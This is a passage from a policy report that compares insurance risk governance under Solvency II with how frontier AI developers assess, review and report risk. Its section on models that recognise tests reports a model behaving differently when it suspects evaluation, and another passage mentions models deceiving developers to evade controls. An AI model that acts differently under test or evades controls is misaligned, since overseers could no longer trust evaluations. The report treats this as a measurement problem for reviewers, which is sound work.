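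| Link to business plan | Required | None | Decision to release the model | Decisions on development and deployment |
| Board ownership | Board steers, challenges and approves | None required | No board approval of each report | Board informed; approves in one special case |
| Aggregation | All material risks together | None required | Risks of that model | Overall rating in words |
| Out-of-cycle trigger | Significant change in risk profile | None; incidents go in separate reports | Justification materially undermined | A much more capable or riskier model |
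| Recipient | Insurance supervisor | State authority | EU AI Office | Public, staff, board and trustees |

Developers report more often than insurers do, though the other differences matter more. They may even do so too often for careful work. According to its policy's change log, Anthropic once finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

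Suppose a developer runs four models, puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% for each, and sets a limit of 0.5% for any one model. Each model is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is somewhere between 0.3% and 1.2%. It is close to 0.3% if a single shared failure, such as a breakdown of the monitoring system, would affect all four at once, and close to 1.2% if they would fail separately. Four Model Reports do not show where in that range the company's total risk falls, because no one has to examine what the models have in common. Developers cannot yet estimate such probabilities well, but the same problem arises with verbal ratings, since a board cannot work out the total risk from four ratings of "low".

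Anthropic gives an overall assessment, which is an advance on reports about single models. But its policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly does not adopt the legal definitions. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California's SB 53 but might fall outside Anthropic's Risk Report. SB 53 also names cyberattacks in its definition, but they are not among the four threats the policy requires every report to cover. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so readers still have to combine several sources to see the total risk.

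**Plans for the coming year.** The coastal insurer in the last section found the flaw in its growth plan before it sold the policies. None of the AI documents has to include an equivalent test of the developer's plans. A developer might plan to triple its computing power by next December and hand most of its research to AI agents, but its Risk Report would describe the models it had in July, with a section on how it intends to monitor and reduce the risks from then on. METR's doubt about the early warning threshold shows why this matters. In November, the argument was about whether the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. A projection made in February would have required the company to estimate when it would reach the threshold and what safeguards it would need by then.

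A three-to-five-year projection would be mostly guesswork for an AI developer. Twelve to eighteen months might be about right, since developers already have to order chips and plan training runs that far ahead.

An insurer's board must challenge and approve the ORSA. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, approve the Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the directors, then receive the report along with the internal criticism that staff wrote. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already create. An insurer could not use that argument, because another company's weakness does not make its own policyholders safer.

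The state laws require even less of directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that officers and directors in Illinois must receive quarterly summaries of what employees have disclosed through an anonymous internal channel. Those summaries could alert a director to a problem only if an employee had disclosed it.

**Changes between reports.** Under Article 45(5), an insurer that loses its reinsurer has to repeat its ORSA. The equivalent for a developer would be losing an important safeguard. Anthropic's off-cycle updates are due when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed publicly, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. But the policy generally leaves changes in safeguards to the next Risk Report. A company that discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters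 the week after publishing a report could wait almost six months to tell the public and still comply with this policy.

State incident reports do not fill this gap. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Much else can go wrong before either threshold is met. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hacking case involving OpenAI. The threshold for a new assessment should be lower than for an accident report, because the assessment is meant to reconsider the risk while there is still time to act.

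An insurance supervisor receives the whole ORSA. In AI, a California authority receives summaries about internal use, the EU AI Office receives reports on models for sale, and the public receives whatever the company chooses to publish. A company could describe a model's safeguards to the EU AI Office and the model's internal use to the California authority, and neither would necessarily see how the two relate. Under the 2027 amendments, insurance supervisors will be able to combine results across companies. That would be hard to do for AI developers because their documents differ so much in scope and definitions.

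### How the published frameworks score

An insurer bases its ORSA on a written policy. An AI developer's frontier AI framework would have to serve as that policy. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave 780 scores, with quotations and reasons.

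The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that had adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best practice of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

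The 54% score is useful evidence against the complaint that companies cannot do more, because at least one competitor had already committed in writing to each of those practices. It also shows how much no company has committed to. Even the imaginary company would score only 39% for risk analysis, so copying peers would not give any company a sound method for estimating the risk.

An ORSA relies on some of the areas where the companies are weakest. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Without some limit, the coastal insurer's board would have had nothing to compare the storm results with. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. They concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and hacking, so a self-assessment based on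 these frameworks would probably overlook risks outside those categories.

The scores assess companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice, and measure whether those commitments exist more than how good they are. The criteria come from an earlier framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so a company with a different idea of good risk management could fairly object to some of them. The scores are also a year old, and no newer scoring on the same criteria seems to have appeared. Anthropic rewrote its policy from scratch in February 2026, so its 34% score is for a policy no longer in force.

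Revisions can also lower a score. Stelling and colleagues found some that had made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change, which should at least make such cases easier to spot.

The median company was furthest behind its peers' best practice in governance, by 55 percentage points. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These roles also need the least new science, since insurers, banks and airlines have had them for decades.

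## Setting up the risk management function

The coastal insurer avoided a bad decision because someone showed its board that the growth plan would fail after a storm. At most insurers, that is the risk management function's job. AI developers employ many people who study the dangers of their models, but few of these companies have said publicly who is responsible for risk across the whole company.

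### What the function does

According to EIOPA's rulebook page *Risk Management*, Article 44 of the 2009 directive requires an insurer's risk management system to cover areas including pricing and reserves, investments, cash, operational risk and reinsurance. Better Regulation's *Article 259 Risk Management System* states that the insurer must also document its risk tolerance limits and who is responsible for what.

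The risk management function keeps this system working. It does not take over the decisions of other departments, so underwriters still choose which houses to insure. EIOPA's *Risk management function*, the page on Article 269 of the delegated regulation, lists its tasks:

- helping the board and the other functions to run the system
- monitoring the system itself
- monitoring the risk profile of the whole company
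- reporting in detail on exposures, and advising the board on risk, including in strategy, mergers and major projects
- identifying and assessing emerging risks, as well as sustainability risks such as climate change

Monitoring the whole company matters because each department sees only its own losses. Suppose the coastal insurer has bought the reinsurance, so a severe storm would leave it with own funds of €132 million and a solvency ratio of 139%. Its investment department has also lent money to hotels on the same coast, and the storm would cause a €10 million loss on those loans. That would reduce own funds to €122 million and the ratio to 128%, below the board's limit of 130%. Neither department would notice, because the underwriters don't know about the loans and the investment managers don't know about the storm model. Similarly, one team at an AI developer might give a model access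 to new tools in the same week that another switches off a monitoring system for repairs.

Because the risk management function advises on strategy, it is involved before the insurer makes strategic decisions. For an AI developer, the equivalent decisions would include starting a large training run, buying a year's supply of chips and handing research over to AI agents.

If an insurer has an internal model, the risk management function builds, validates and documents it, and tells the board how well it performs and what needs improvement. Having the same function build and validate the model is a weakness, so a sensible insurer gives the two jobs to different people within the function. AI developers face the same problem when the team that designs a test for dangerous capabilities also decides whether the test is good enough.

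### Independence and access to the board

An insurer must organise each key function so that nobody can influence it in ways that compromise its objectivity. According to EIOPA's *Specific provisions*, the page on Article 268, the people in these functions report to the board, can speak to any member of staff on their own initiative, and have unrestricted access to all the information they need. They must also promptly report any major problem in their area to the board.

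The right to approach any employee matters because a risk officer who has to go through a department head will tend to hear what that head wants the board to hear. At an AI developer, "all relevant information" would have to include raw test results, records of what models did inside the company, and model versions without safeguards.

None of these articles gives the function a veto. It can warn the board, but the board may proceed anyway. The function's influence therefore depends heavily on who runs it and how easily the company can remove them.

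### Who may hold the job, and who hears when they leave

Article 42, *Fit and proper requirements for persons who effectively run the undertaking*, requires people in key functions to be "fit", with adequate qualifications, knowledge and experience, and "proper", meaning of good repute. Insurers need a written policy for checking both. According to EIOPA's *Fit and proper requirements*, the check covers experience in insurance, other financial sectors or other businesses.

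It is harder to say who would be fit to do this at an AI developer. A machine learning researcher may never have run a risk function, and a risk officer from a nuclear power company may not be able to tell when a test of a model has gone wrong. Actuaries have professional exams, but AI has no established equivalent. A developer would probably need a team with both backgrounds, led by someone who can challenge the chief scientist and understand the answer.

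The 2027 amendments to the directive strengthen an insurer's duty to tell the supervisor who is responsible for each key function. Under the current text, as EIOPA reproduces it, an insurer must supply the information needed to assess anyone newly appointed to manage it, and report when it has replaced someone because they were no longer fit and proper. From 30 January 2027, it must also give its reasons whenever the person responsible for a key function changes. Supervisors must have the power to make an insurer remove someone who is not fit and proper.

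The removal power protects policyholders from incompetent risk officers, but it does not protect a competent officer whom the chief executive dislikes. The duty to give reasons offers that officer more protection, since an insurer that dismisses its head of risk a week after an argument about a takeover must explain the dismissal to an authority that can ask follow-up questions. The insurer could still give a false reason or pay the person to leave quietly.

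### Four functions, four people

From January 2027, the new Article 41(2a) will also require insurers to appoint a different person to each of the four key functions. Each function must work independently of the other three.

As an exception, small and non-complex insurers, and others that first get the supervisor's approval, may let the person responsible for risk management, compliance or the actuarial function also hold another of these roles, do another job in the company or sit on the board. The insurer must manage any conflicts of interest, and combining roles must not stop the person from doing the work properly.

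The exceptions do not extend to internal audit, which the new directive strictly separates from the other key functions. The existing delegated regulation, as reproduced by Better Regulation, allows internal audit staff to carry out other key functions if, among other conditions, no conflict of interest arises and separate staff would cost too much for the size of the company. Insurers preparing for 2027 should check the detailed rules in this section against the amended delegated regulation, which Ashurst expects to apply from the same date.

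The small-firm exceptions are irrelevant to an AI developer with billions of dollars in revenue. Four senior appointments would cost it very little compared with its spending on chips. The shortage of qualified people is a more serious objection, but it applies mostly to the technical jobs and much less to compliance or audit.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for AI already has a similar provision. Under Commitment 8, signatories define who is responsible for managing the systemic risks of their models, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

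Measure 8.1, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides the work into four responsibilities. It also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be sufficient, with simpler versions for small and medium-sized companies. The table's last column gives the nearest equivalent at an insurer.

| Responsibility | Work involved | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement | Nearest equivalent at an insurer |
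|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or other independent body | The board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them | Heads of underwriting and investment |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Risk management function |
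| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar | Internal audit |

Under the rule in the third row, the executive who monitors the risk must not also run the research or products that create it. This rule would require the biggest change at a typical developer. It is narrower than the separation in Article 41(2a), but it covers the two jobs that most need to be separated. The Code has no direct counterpart to the actuarial function, which checks an insurer's technical estimates.

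Measure 8.1 leaves signatories to allocate responsibilities as is "suitable" for their structure. Its general rule refers to internal and external assurance providers only "if available", although the arrangement presumed to satisfy the measure includes an internal audit function or its equivalent. The Code sets no comparable timetable for assurance, whereas an insurer's internal audit function must, according to EIOPA, report to the board in writing at least once a year and verify that the company has complied with the board's resulting decisions.

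On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, guidance on how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measures using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each rule, taking account of proportionality, and then compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A developer about to assign these roles should start with that checklist. It will also want to record its answers, because the AI Office can ask for the key decisions behind its risk management.

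Measure 8.2 lists the resources as staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power has no real parallel in Solvency II and may be the most important of the four. If a risk team needs thousands of chips for a week to test a model properly, and the research department controls all the chips, that department effectively decides how thorough the test will be.

Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture. Staff can challenge decisions about risk, the company acts on internal reports, and nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information about systemic risks if they have good reason to believe it is true. Another example is an anonymous survey finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. A board could at least measure this every year and compare it with the year before.

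The Code has no fitness test for the people in these roles, and signatories need not notify the AI Office when one of them leaves. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Those powers concern the company and its models, and the Code has no equivalent of the insurance supervisor's power over individual appointments.

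### A risk officer or the safety team

A developer could assign the risk management function to its existing safety team. Its members know the models, already have access, and have the researchers' respect. A risk officer hired from outside would depend on them for almost all information.

A safety team often builds the safeguards as well as assessing them. If it has spent six months on a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, it is badly placed to tell the board that the filter doesn't work. It may also report to the head of research, who wants to release the model. In the Code's terms, such a team's role is mostly "ownership", and the company still needs someone for "support and monitoring".

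The better design is probably a small risk function with its own technical staff, separate from the team that builds safeguards. The safety team would write the first assessment. The risk function would rerun the most important tests, look for risks that fall between teams and write its own opinion for the board. Even five or six good engineers could do this if they had the access rights in Article 268. The company would slow down somewhat and have to move a few scarce people away from building safeguards.

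Martino Lena points to a further task for the function. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. A risk function could log each decision, who made it and why. The board would then see if someone had cancelled the last two weeks of testing, which would be hard to spot in a polished report.

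### Escalating a decision or stopping it

Under the insurance approach, the risk officer reports to the board, and the board decides. This works tolerably well when a bad decision takes years to cause damage, because the board can still change course at its next meeting. But an AI developer can release a model in an afternoon, and if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot take them back.

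A full veto would solve this, but a temporary hold seems more workable. With a veto, research and product heads might stop worrying about risk because somebody else had the last word, and a chief executive would have a strong reason to appoint a risk officer who never used it. With a hold, if the head of research wanted to release a model and the risk officer thought a test result needed another look, the officer could stop the release for up to ten days. The board's risk committee would have to hear both sides and decide within that time, and it would record its reasons. If it did not decide, the hold would lapse.

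The hold should also cover internal use. A decision to let a model approve changes to its own training code has no launch date or press release, so a developer could easily make it without consulting the risk officer.

A developer could have the officer work with the chief executive day to day and report directly to the board committee. The committee would need to meet the officer regularly without other executives present, because if the officer may go to the board only in an emergency, every visit will look like an accusation.

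### Pay and removal

Under Solvency II, the bonuses of people in key functions must be independent of the performance of the departments they control. Article 275 (EIOPA, *Remuneration policy*) also requires insurers to wait at least three years before paying a substantial part of the bonuses of senior staff and others who materially affect the company's risks. Those people may not use hedging or insurance to cancel out the effect.

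These rules would be awkward for AI developers, which pay many of their staff partly in shares. Suppose a risk officer earns $400,000 a year and holds $4 million in company shares. If the officer recommends delaying a release and the delay lowers the share price by 10%, the officer loses $400,000, a year's salary. Basing the bonus on the quality of the risk work would not remove this conflict, because the value of the shares depends on the same models the officer checks. The company could pay the officer mostly in cash and have the board committee set the amount. It could also defer the bonus and reduce it if an assessment turned out to be careless. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters lasted eleven months, so a bonus paid after six months would have come too early to reflect it.

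A developer could go further than the Code on the risk officer's removal without waiting for a new law. It could promise in its frontier AI framework that only the board committee may dismiss the officer, and that the developer will send the reasons for any dismissal to the authorities that receive its risk reports. Under SB 53, the promise would have some legal force while it stayed in the framework.

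### What is known about the main developers

SaferAI's low scores for risk officers suggest that companies' published arrangements are limited. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' public documents with the measures in the Code's third draft. Such comparisons can show what a company has put in writing, but not whether its risk officer has any influence.

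Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is probably the closest role to a named risk officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the role. A founder has standing that a newly hired risk officer would lack. But an executive responsible for research could not also fill the support and monitoring role in the arrangement that the Code presumes to comply. A company organised this way would need to give that role to another executive or show compliance another way.

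OpenAI relies more on a committee. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company outlined in July 2026 how its safety practices align with the Code. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also gives the main reviews to internal councils. A committee has a wider range of expertise than one officer, but it makes it harder to identify who failed to raise a concern.

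A recent resignation is relevant to how much standing the people who write these documents have. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

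This is one person's judgment, which his former employer answered only in general terms, and it does not establish that any particular safety report was wrong. People also leave jobs for mixed reasons. Still, Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the company treated the findings that went into its reports, and outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's reply. If he had been responsible for a key function at an insurer under the 2027 rules, the insurer would have had to tell its supervisor why he was being replaced. The supervisor could then have questioned both sides and examined the records. The Code does not require developers to give the AI Office such notice when someone in a comparable role leaves, so the office may have to learn of a resignation from the press.

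## Independent checks on the technical estimates

The coastal insurer's ORSA began with own funds of €160 million. That figure depends on the insurer's technical provisions, the sums it sets aside for future claims. If the provisions are too low, its own funds and every ratio in the assessment are too high, and a risk officer who works from the same numbers may never notice. Solvency II requires the actuarial function to check the provisions.

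An AI developer's assessment would depend just as much on estimates, mainly of what its models can do and how often its safeguards fail. The EU's Code of Practice has no such function, so a developer would have to design its own.

### What the actuarial function does

Article 48 of the 2009 Solvency II Directive gives the actuarial function nine tasks, most of which concern the technical provisions. The function coordinates the calculation, makes sure the methods and assumptions are appropriate, assesses the data, compares earlier estimates with what happened, and tells the board how reliable the result is. It also oversees the calculation when the insurer has too little good data for a normal actuarial method and has to use approximations or judge claims case by case. EIOPA expects the function to explain the reasons for its assumptions when it works case by case. AI developers would nearly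 always have too little good data for a normal actuarial method, so they would also have to rely on approximations or case-by-case judgment.

The function also gives the board its opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy and reinsurance. EIOPA's *Actuarial function*, the rulebook page on Article 272 of the delegated regulation, lists what these opinions must cover. For underwriting, they include whether premiums will pay for future claims and whether the insurer is attracting riskier customers over time. If the coastal insurer charges everyone the same price, for example, it may end up insuring most of the houses nearest the sea. For reinsurance, they include the reinsurer's credit standing and how much cover the insurer can expect under stress. At the coastal insurer, the function should use this opinion to warn the board that the storm could also bankrupt the reinsurer.

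At least once a year, the actuarial function sends the board a written report that identifies any deficiencies and recommends how to fix them. When it reports on the technical provisions, it must include a sensitivity analysis showing how much they depend on each major risk.

Under Article 48, the people who do this work must know enough actuarial and financial mathematics for the insurer's risks, but EU law does not require them to be qualified actuaries. The 2025 directive leaves the article unchanged.

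### Comparing estimates with actual claims

The core of the technical provisions is a best estimate, the probability-weighted average of possible outcomes. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Domestic Actuarial Regime and Related Governance Requirements under Solvency II* (2018) points out that this estimate should contain no extra caution. An insurer that wants a cushion holds it separately, as capital. This makes the estimate testable, because over several years it should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low.

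Suppose that at the end of each year, the coastal insurer estimates the total cost of that year's claims. By now it has settled nearly all the claims from 2019 to 2023.

| Year of claims | First estimate (€ million) | Actual cost (€ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40 | 44 | +10% |
| 2020 | 42 | 45 | +7% |
| 2021 | 45 | 50 | +11% |
| 2022 | 48 | 52 | +8% |
| 2023 | 50 | 55 | +10% |
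| Total | 225 | 246 | +9% |

Any one of these differences could be bad luck. But if each estimate were as likely to be too high as too low, all five would be too low only one time in 32. That calculation assumes the years are independent, and they may not be, because a jump in builders' wages could have raised the cost of several years' claims at once. Something is probably wrong, but the cause can't be identified from these figures.

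The actuaries therefore split the claims by type. For theft and fire, the estimates came to €125 million and the claims to €124 million. For water damage, the estimates came to €100 million and the claims to €122 million, so almost all of the error was there. The staff had based their water damage estimates on claims that the company had closed within a year. Slow leaks take longer to settle and cost more, so the data left out the most expensive cases.

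The insurer holds €30 million for water damage. If the same 22% error applies, it needs another €6.6 million. After buying reinsurance, it had €8.5 million more than its overall solvency needs. The correction would use up most of that, ignoring tax and any change in the SCR.

EIOPA's guidelines require the actuarial function to report material deviations to the board, investigate their causes and, where applicable, propose changes to the assumptions or the model. The Central Bank of Ireland also requires Irish insurers to separate deviations that look like ordinary volatility from those that cast doubt on the data, methods or assumptions. Without that rule, managers could attribute every bad year to chance, and they would have some reason to, because low estimates make profits look higher.

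### When the same people calculate and check

The actuarial function may both calculate an insurer's technical provisions and review them. Article 48 of the Solvency II Directive requires it to coordinate the calculation, and EIOPA lets each insurer decide who does it. EIOPA's guidelines on technical provisions, available on the website of the Austrian supervisor FMA, describe others doing the calculation while the actuarial function coordinates and validates it. But an insurer with only four actuaries may well have them both calculate and validate the provisions.

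In that case, EIOPA expects the insurer to guard against conflicts of interest and to be able to show that its validation is independent of its calculation. How much separation it needs depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the risks. This safeguard is fairly weak, because two actuaries who trained together and report to the same manager can check each other's work and still both overlook slow leaks.

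Ireland goes further by requiring an outside actuary, who must not have helped prepare the figures, to review the technical provisions of all but the lowest-impact insurers every two, three or five years, depending on the insurer's importance. The same firm may do no more than three reviews in a row. For major types of non-life insurance, the Central Bank of Ireland expects the reviewer to recalculate the provisions. A reviewer who started again from the full claims file would probably find the coastal insurer's missing leaks, whereas reading the report alone would show only a sensible method applied correctly.

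In July 2026, the central bank proposed to tighten these reviews. William Fry's *Central Bank Consults on Revised Domestic Actuarial Regime for Irish (Re)Insurers* (2026) reports that insurers would send every review to the supervisor, instead of only those it requests. After three reviews, a firm could not review the same insurer again until other firms had done the next three. The proposals also drop the wording that lets less important insurers use a reviewer from their own group. The consultation closed on 20 October.

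The same proposals would remove a rule that might suit AI developers well. The head of the actuarial function at an Irish insurer must currently give the board an opinion on each ORSA alongside the results. This opinion covers the range of risks, the adequacy of the stress scenarios and whether the financial projections are appropriate. The central bank would still expect actuaries to contribute to the ORSA, but the board would no longer be guaranteed a separate opinion. A developer's board has less experience of such assessments than an insurer's, so it would probably benefit more from receiving one.

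### The counterpart at an AI developer

At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a few people who judge how far the board can rely on the tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards, and who did not run those tests themselves.

Independent reviewers would start with the methods. If testers asked a model for help with a bioweapon, got two refusals and stopped, the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps trying for a month. The reviewers would then look at the data. A model that saw the test questions during training may score well without having the ability being tested, and a safeguard tested only in English may fail in other languages.

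The reviewers would also keep a record of the research team's predictions. If the team predicted in March that the next model would complete at most 30% of a set of research tasks without help, and in July it completed 55%, the reviewers would ask what the team had missed and whether the same mistake affects its other forecasts. METR provided an independent check on methods and data when it objected to the small staff survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research. A prediction log would let reviewers check the forecasters' track record as well.

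The two actuarial opinions, on underwriting and reinsurance, also have rough equivalents for an AI developer. The first would cover the company's policy for releasing models and using them internally. The second would cover the safeguards the company relies on, including whether they could all fail together, since two filters built from the same model may miss the same disguised request.

The small risk function proposed in the last section would rerun the most important tests and so produce estimates of its own. Someone else should score its predictions. Two or three people could do this, with an outside reviewer every year or so.

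### What internal reviewers, outside evaluators and auditors can see

An internal review team can see the most, including raw results, models without safeguards, records of internal use, and unpublished tests. However, its members work for the company, probably own shares in it, and are likely to hold many of their colleagues' assumptions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the internal criticism that Anthropic's board receives can uncover useful information, but outsiders have little means of judging how strongly either challenged the company.

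*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most third-party assessments of AI developers rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An evaluator can rarely tell from these the exact conditions of a company's test or whether the company withheld a bad result. When developers share confidential information, they generally do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

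Brundage and colleagues propose audits with much deeper access. Auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could examine a model's internals and training, how the company allocates computing power, and its governance records, and they could interview staff. They would also choose their own measures of success. A reviewer who uses the company's measures may miss what the company missed.

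The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can give:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the baseline they recommend for frontier AI in general.
- Level 2 adds more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risk across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

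A board or authority that reads a level 1 or 2 audit should therefore remember that its findings still depend partly on the developer's honesty. The paper was also written partly by staff of organisations that already evaluate AI models or might carry out such audits, so they have some interest in the demand for them. The paper's argument for access does not depend on that interest, and it acknowledges the danger that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

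Proposed safeguards for auditors' independence include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and alternatives to having the audited company pay. The Irish limit of three reviews would be simple to add, but it needs enough competent firms to rotate between, which AI auditing may not have yet.

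An Irish insurer can go two to five years between outside reviews, which would be far too long for AI. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each audit finding and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If an auditor approved a model's safeguards on the assumption that the model had no internet access, the approval would lapse on the day the company connected it.

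### Few catastrophes to compare with

The coastal insurer found its error because it had five years of settled claims. A developer that estimates its chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the true chance was no higher.

Insurers face a milder version of the problem. Under the revised Solvency II rules, they should not rely too heavily on past data for climate risks. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) agrees that insurers need to look ahead, but argues that the principle should apply to every material risk. It would apply to AI too, where the past data would come mostly from weaker models.

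Reviewers can still test estimates of the steps that lead up to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's staff make 20 separate predictions, each giving a 10% chance that someone will get past a particular safeguard within three months. If the staff are right, about two of these breaches should happen. If six happen, the staff were probably overconfident in the safeguards, since six or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the 10% figures were correct and the events independent.

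Near misses also provide evidence about whether estimates are accurate. If Anthropic had estimated beforehand how likely its bioweapon filters were to stay off for more than a month, the eleven-month gap would have tested that estimate, whether or not anyone misused the models. A developer should write down such estimates in advance and record each near miss alongside the estimate it tests.

Neither method fully establishes the probability of a catastrophe. A team that predicts test scores well can still be bad at predicting what a determined attacker will do. The number of near misses also depends on how hard people look for them. If it doubles, the safeguards may have got worse, or staff may be reporting problems more reliably. A company that cuts staff bonuses when near misses occur will soon record fewer of them.

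### Models that recognise tests

An insurer's customers may hide information from it, but the physical risks it covers, such as leaking pipes, do not change when an actuary measures them. An AI model, however, may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a developer can measure its behaviour carefully and still get a misleading result.

More testing does not solve this. If a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 independent tests, a statistician would normally conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of harmful behaviour is below about 0.03%. But if the model recognised 9,000 of those tests and behaved well because of it, only the other 1,000 are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a limit of about 0.3%, ten times higher. Nobody knows exactly which tests the model recognised.

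Developers' system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models, have described such behaviour since at least 2025. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This is better evidence than the remarks alone because it suggests that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Counting the remarks would also miss any test that a model recognised without saying so.

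Reviewers can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or build tests from real tasks so that the model finds them harder to distinguish from real use. Both methods require records of how staff and customers use the model, which are usually available only to an internal team. Studying the model's internal signals requires access to the model itself.

A developer reporting test results to its board could give both the failure rate for all tests and the rate for those where the model showed no sign of recognising that it was being tested. If the second rate is higher, the board should use it for planning and allow for the possibility that even this rate is too low.

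## Climate scenarios as a precedent for risks with no loss record

Climate change is the closest thing insurers have to a risk without a loss record, because their past claims reflect weather that is no longer typical. Since 2021, EIOPA has pressed for insurers to assess climate change in the ORSA anyway, and the law will require it from January 2027.

### Why climate change was hard to fit into the ORSA

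Climate change can cost an insurer money in two ways. Physical risks, such as more frequent floods, come from the weather and the sea. Transition risks come from the move away from fossil fuels. A carbon tax, for example, could wipe out much of the value of an insurer's shares in a coal company.

An ORSA usually looks three to five years ahead. For climate change, EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021) defines the short term as the next five to ten years, the medium term as 30 years and the long term as 80 years. AMICE, an association of mutual insurers, objected to such horizons in its response to EIOPA's draft. In *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion on the use of climate change risk* (2021), it argues that insurers can adjust their premiums, reinsurance and investments as the climate changes, and that numerical forecasts beyond ten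 years are "pure speculation". It makes an exception for a "global cascade of tipping points".

AMICE's argument is reasonable for home insurance, which companies usually sell one year at a time, but weaker for a life insurer that has promised payments decades ahead. It also leaves out the effect on customers. Mack (2025) notes in *Better green than sorry* that raising prices or withdrawing cover makes sense for one insurer but leaves many people without protection if all insurers do it. Insurance covers only about a quarter of the EU's losses from climate-related catastrophes. An AI developer could similarly argue that it will improve its safeguards with each new model. That argument holds if the danger grows little between models and the company can still undo its mistakes.

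Past data are misleading because the risk has a trend. Suppose an insurer's flood losses grow by 3% a year and it estimates them from the average of the last 20 years. It will underestimate this year's losses by about a quarter, and losses 30 years from now by more than two-thirds. Models that could replace the average are also uncertain, because they depend on population, economic growth, government policy and technology. Even someone who knew all of these in advance could not be sure how much damage would follow.

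Before it issued the opinion, EIOPA asked supervisors in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area what insurers were doing about climate risk. The supervisors looked at the ORSAs of 1,682 companies, and at most 13% referred to climate scenarios. Many insurers listed climate change as an emerging risk without working out how it would affect them. Some dismissed it because they had reinsurance. Those that had not calculated the effects blamed missing data, the number of factors involved and the long horizon, all of which an AI developer could also cite today.

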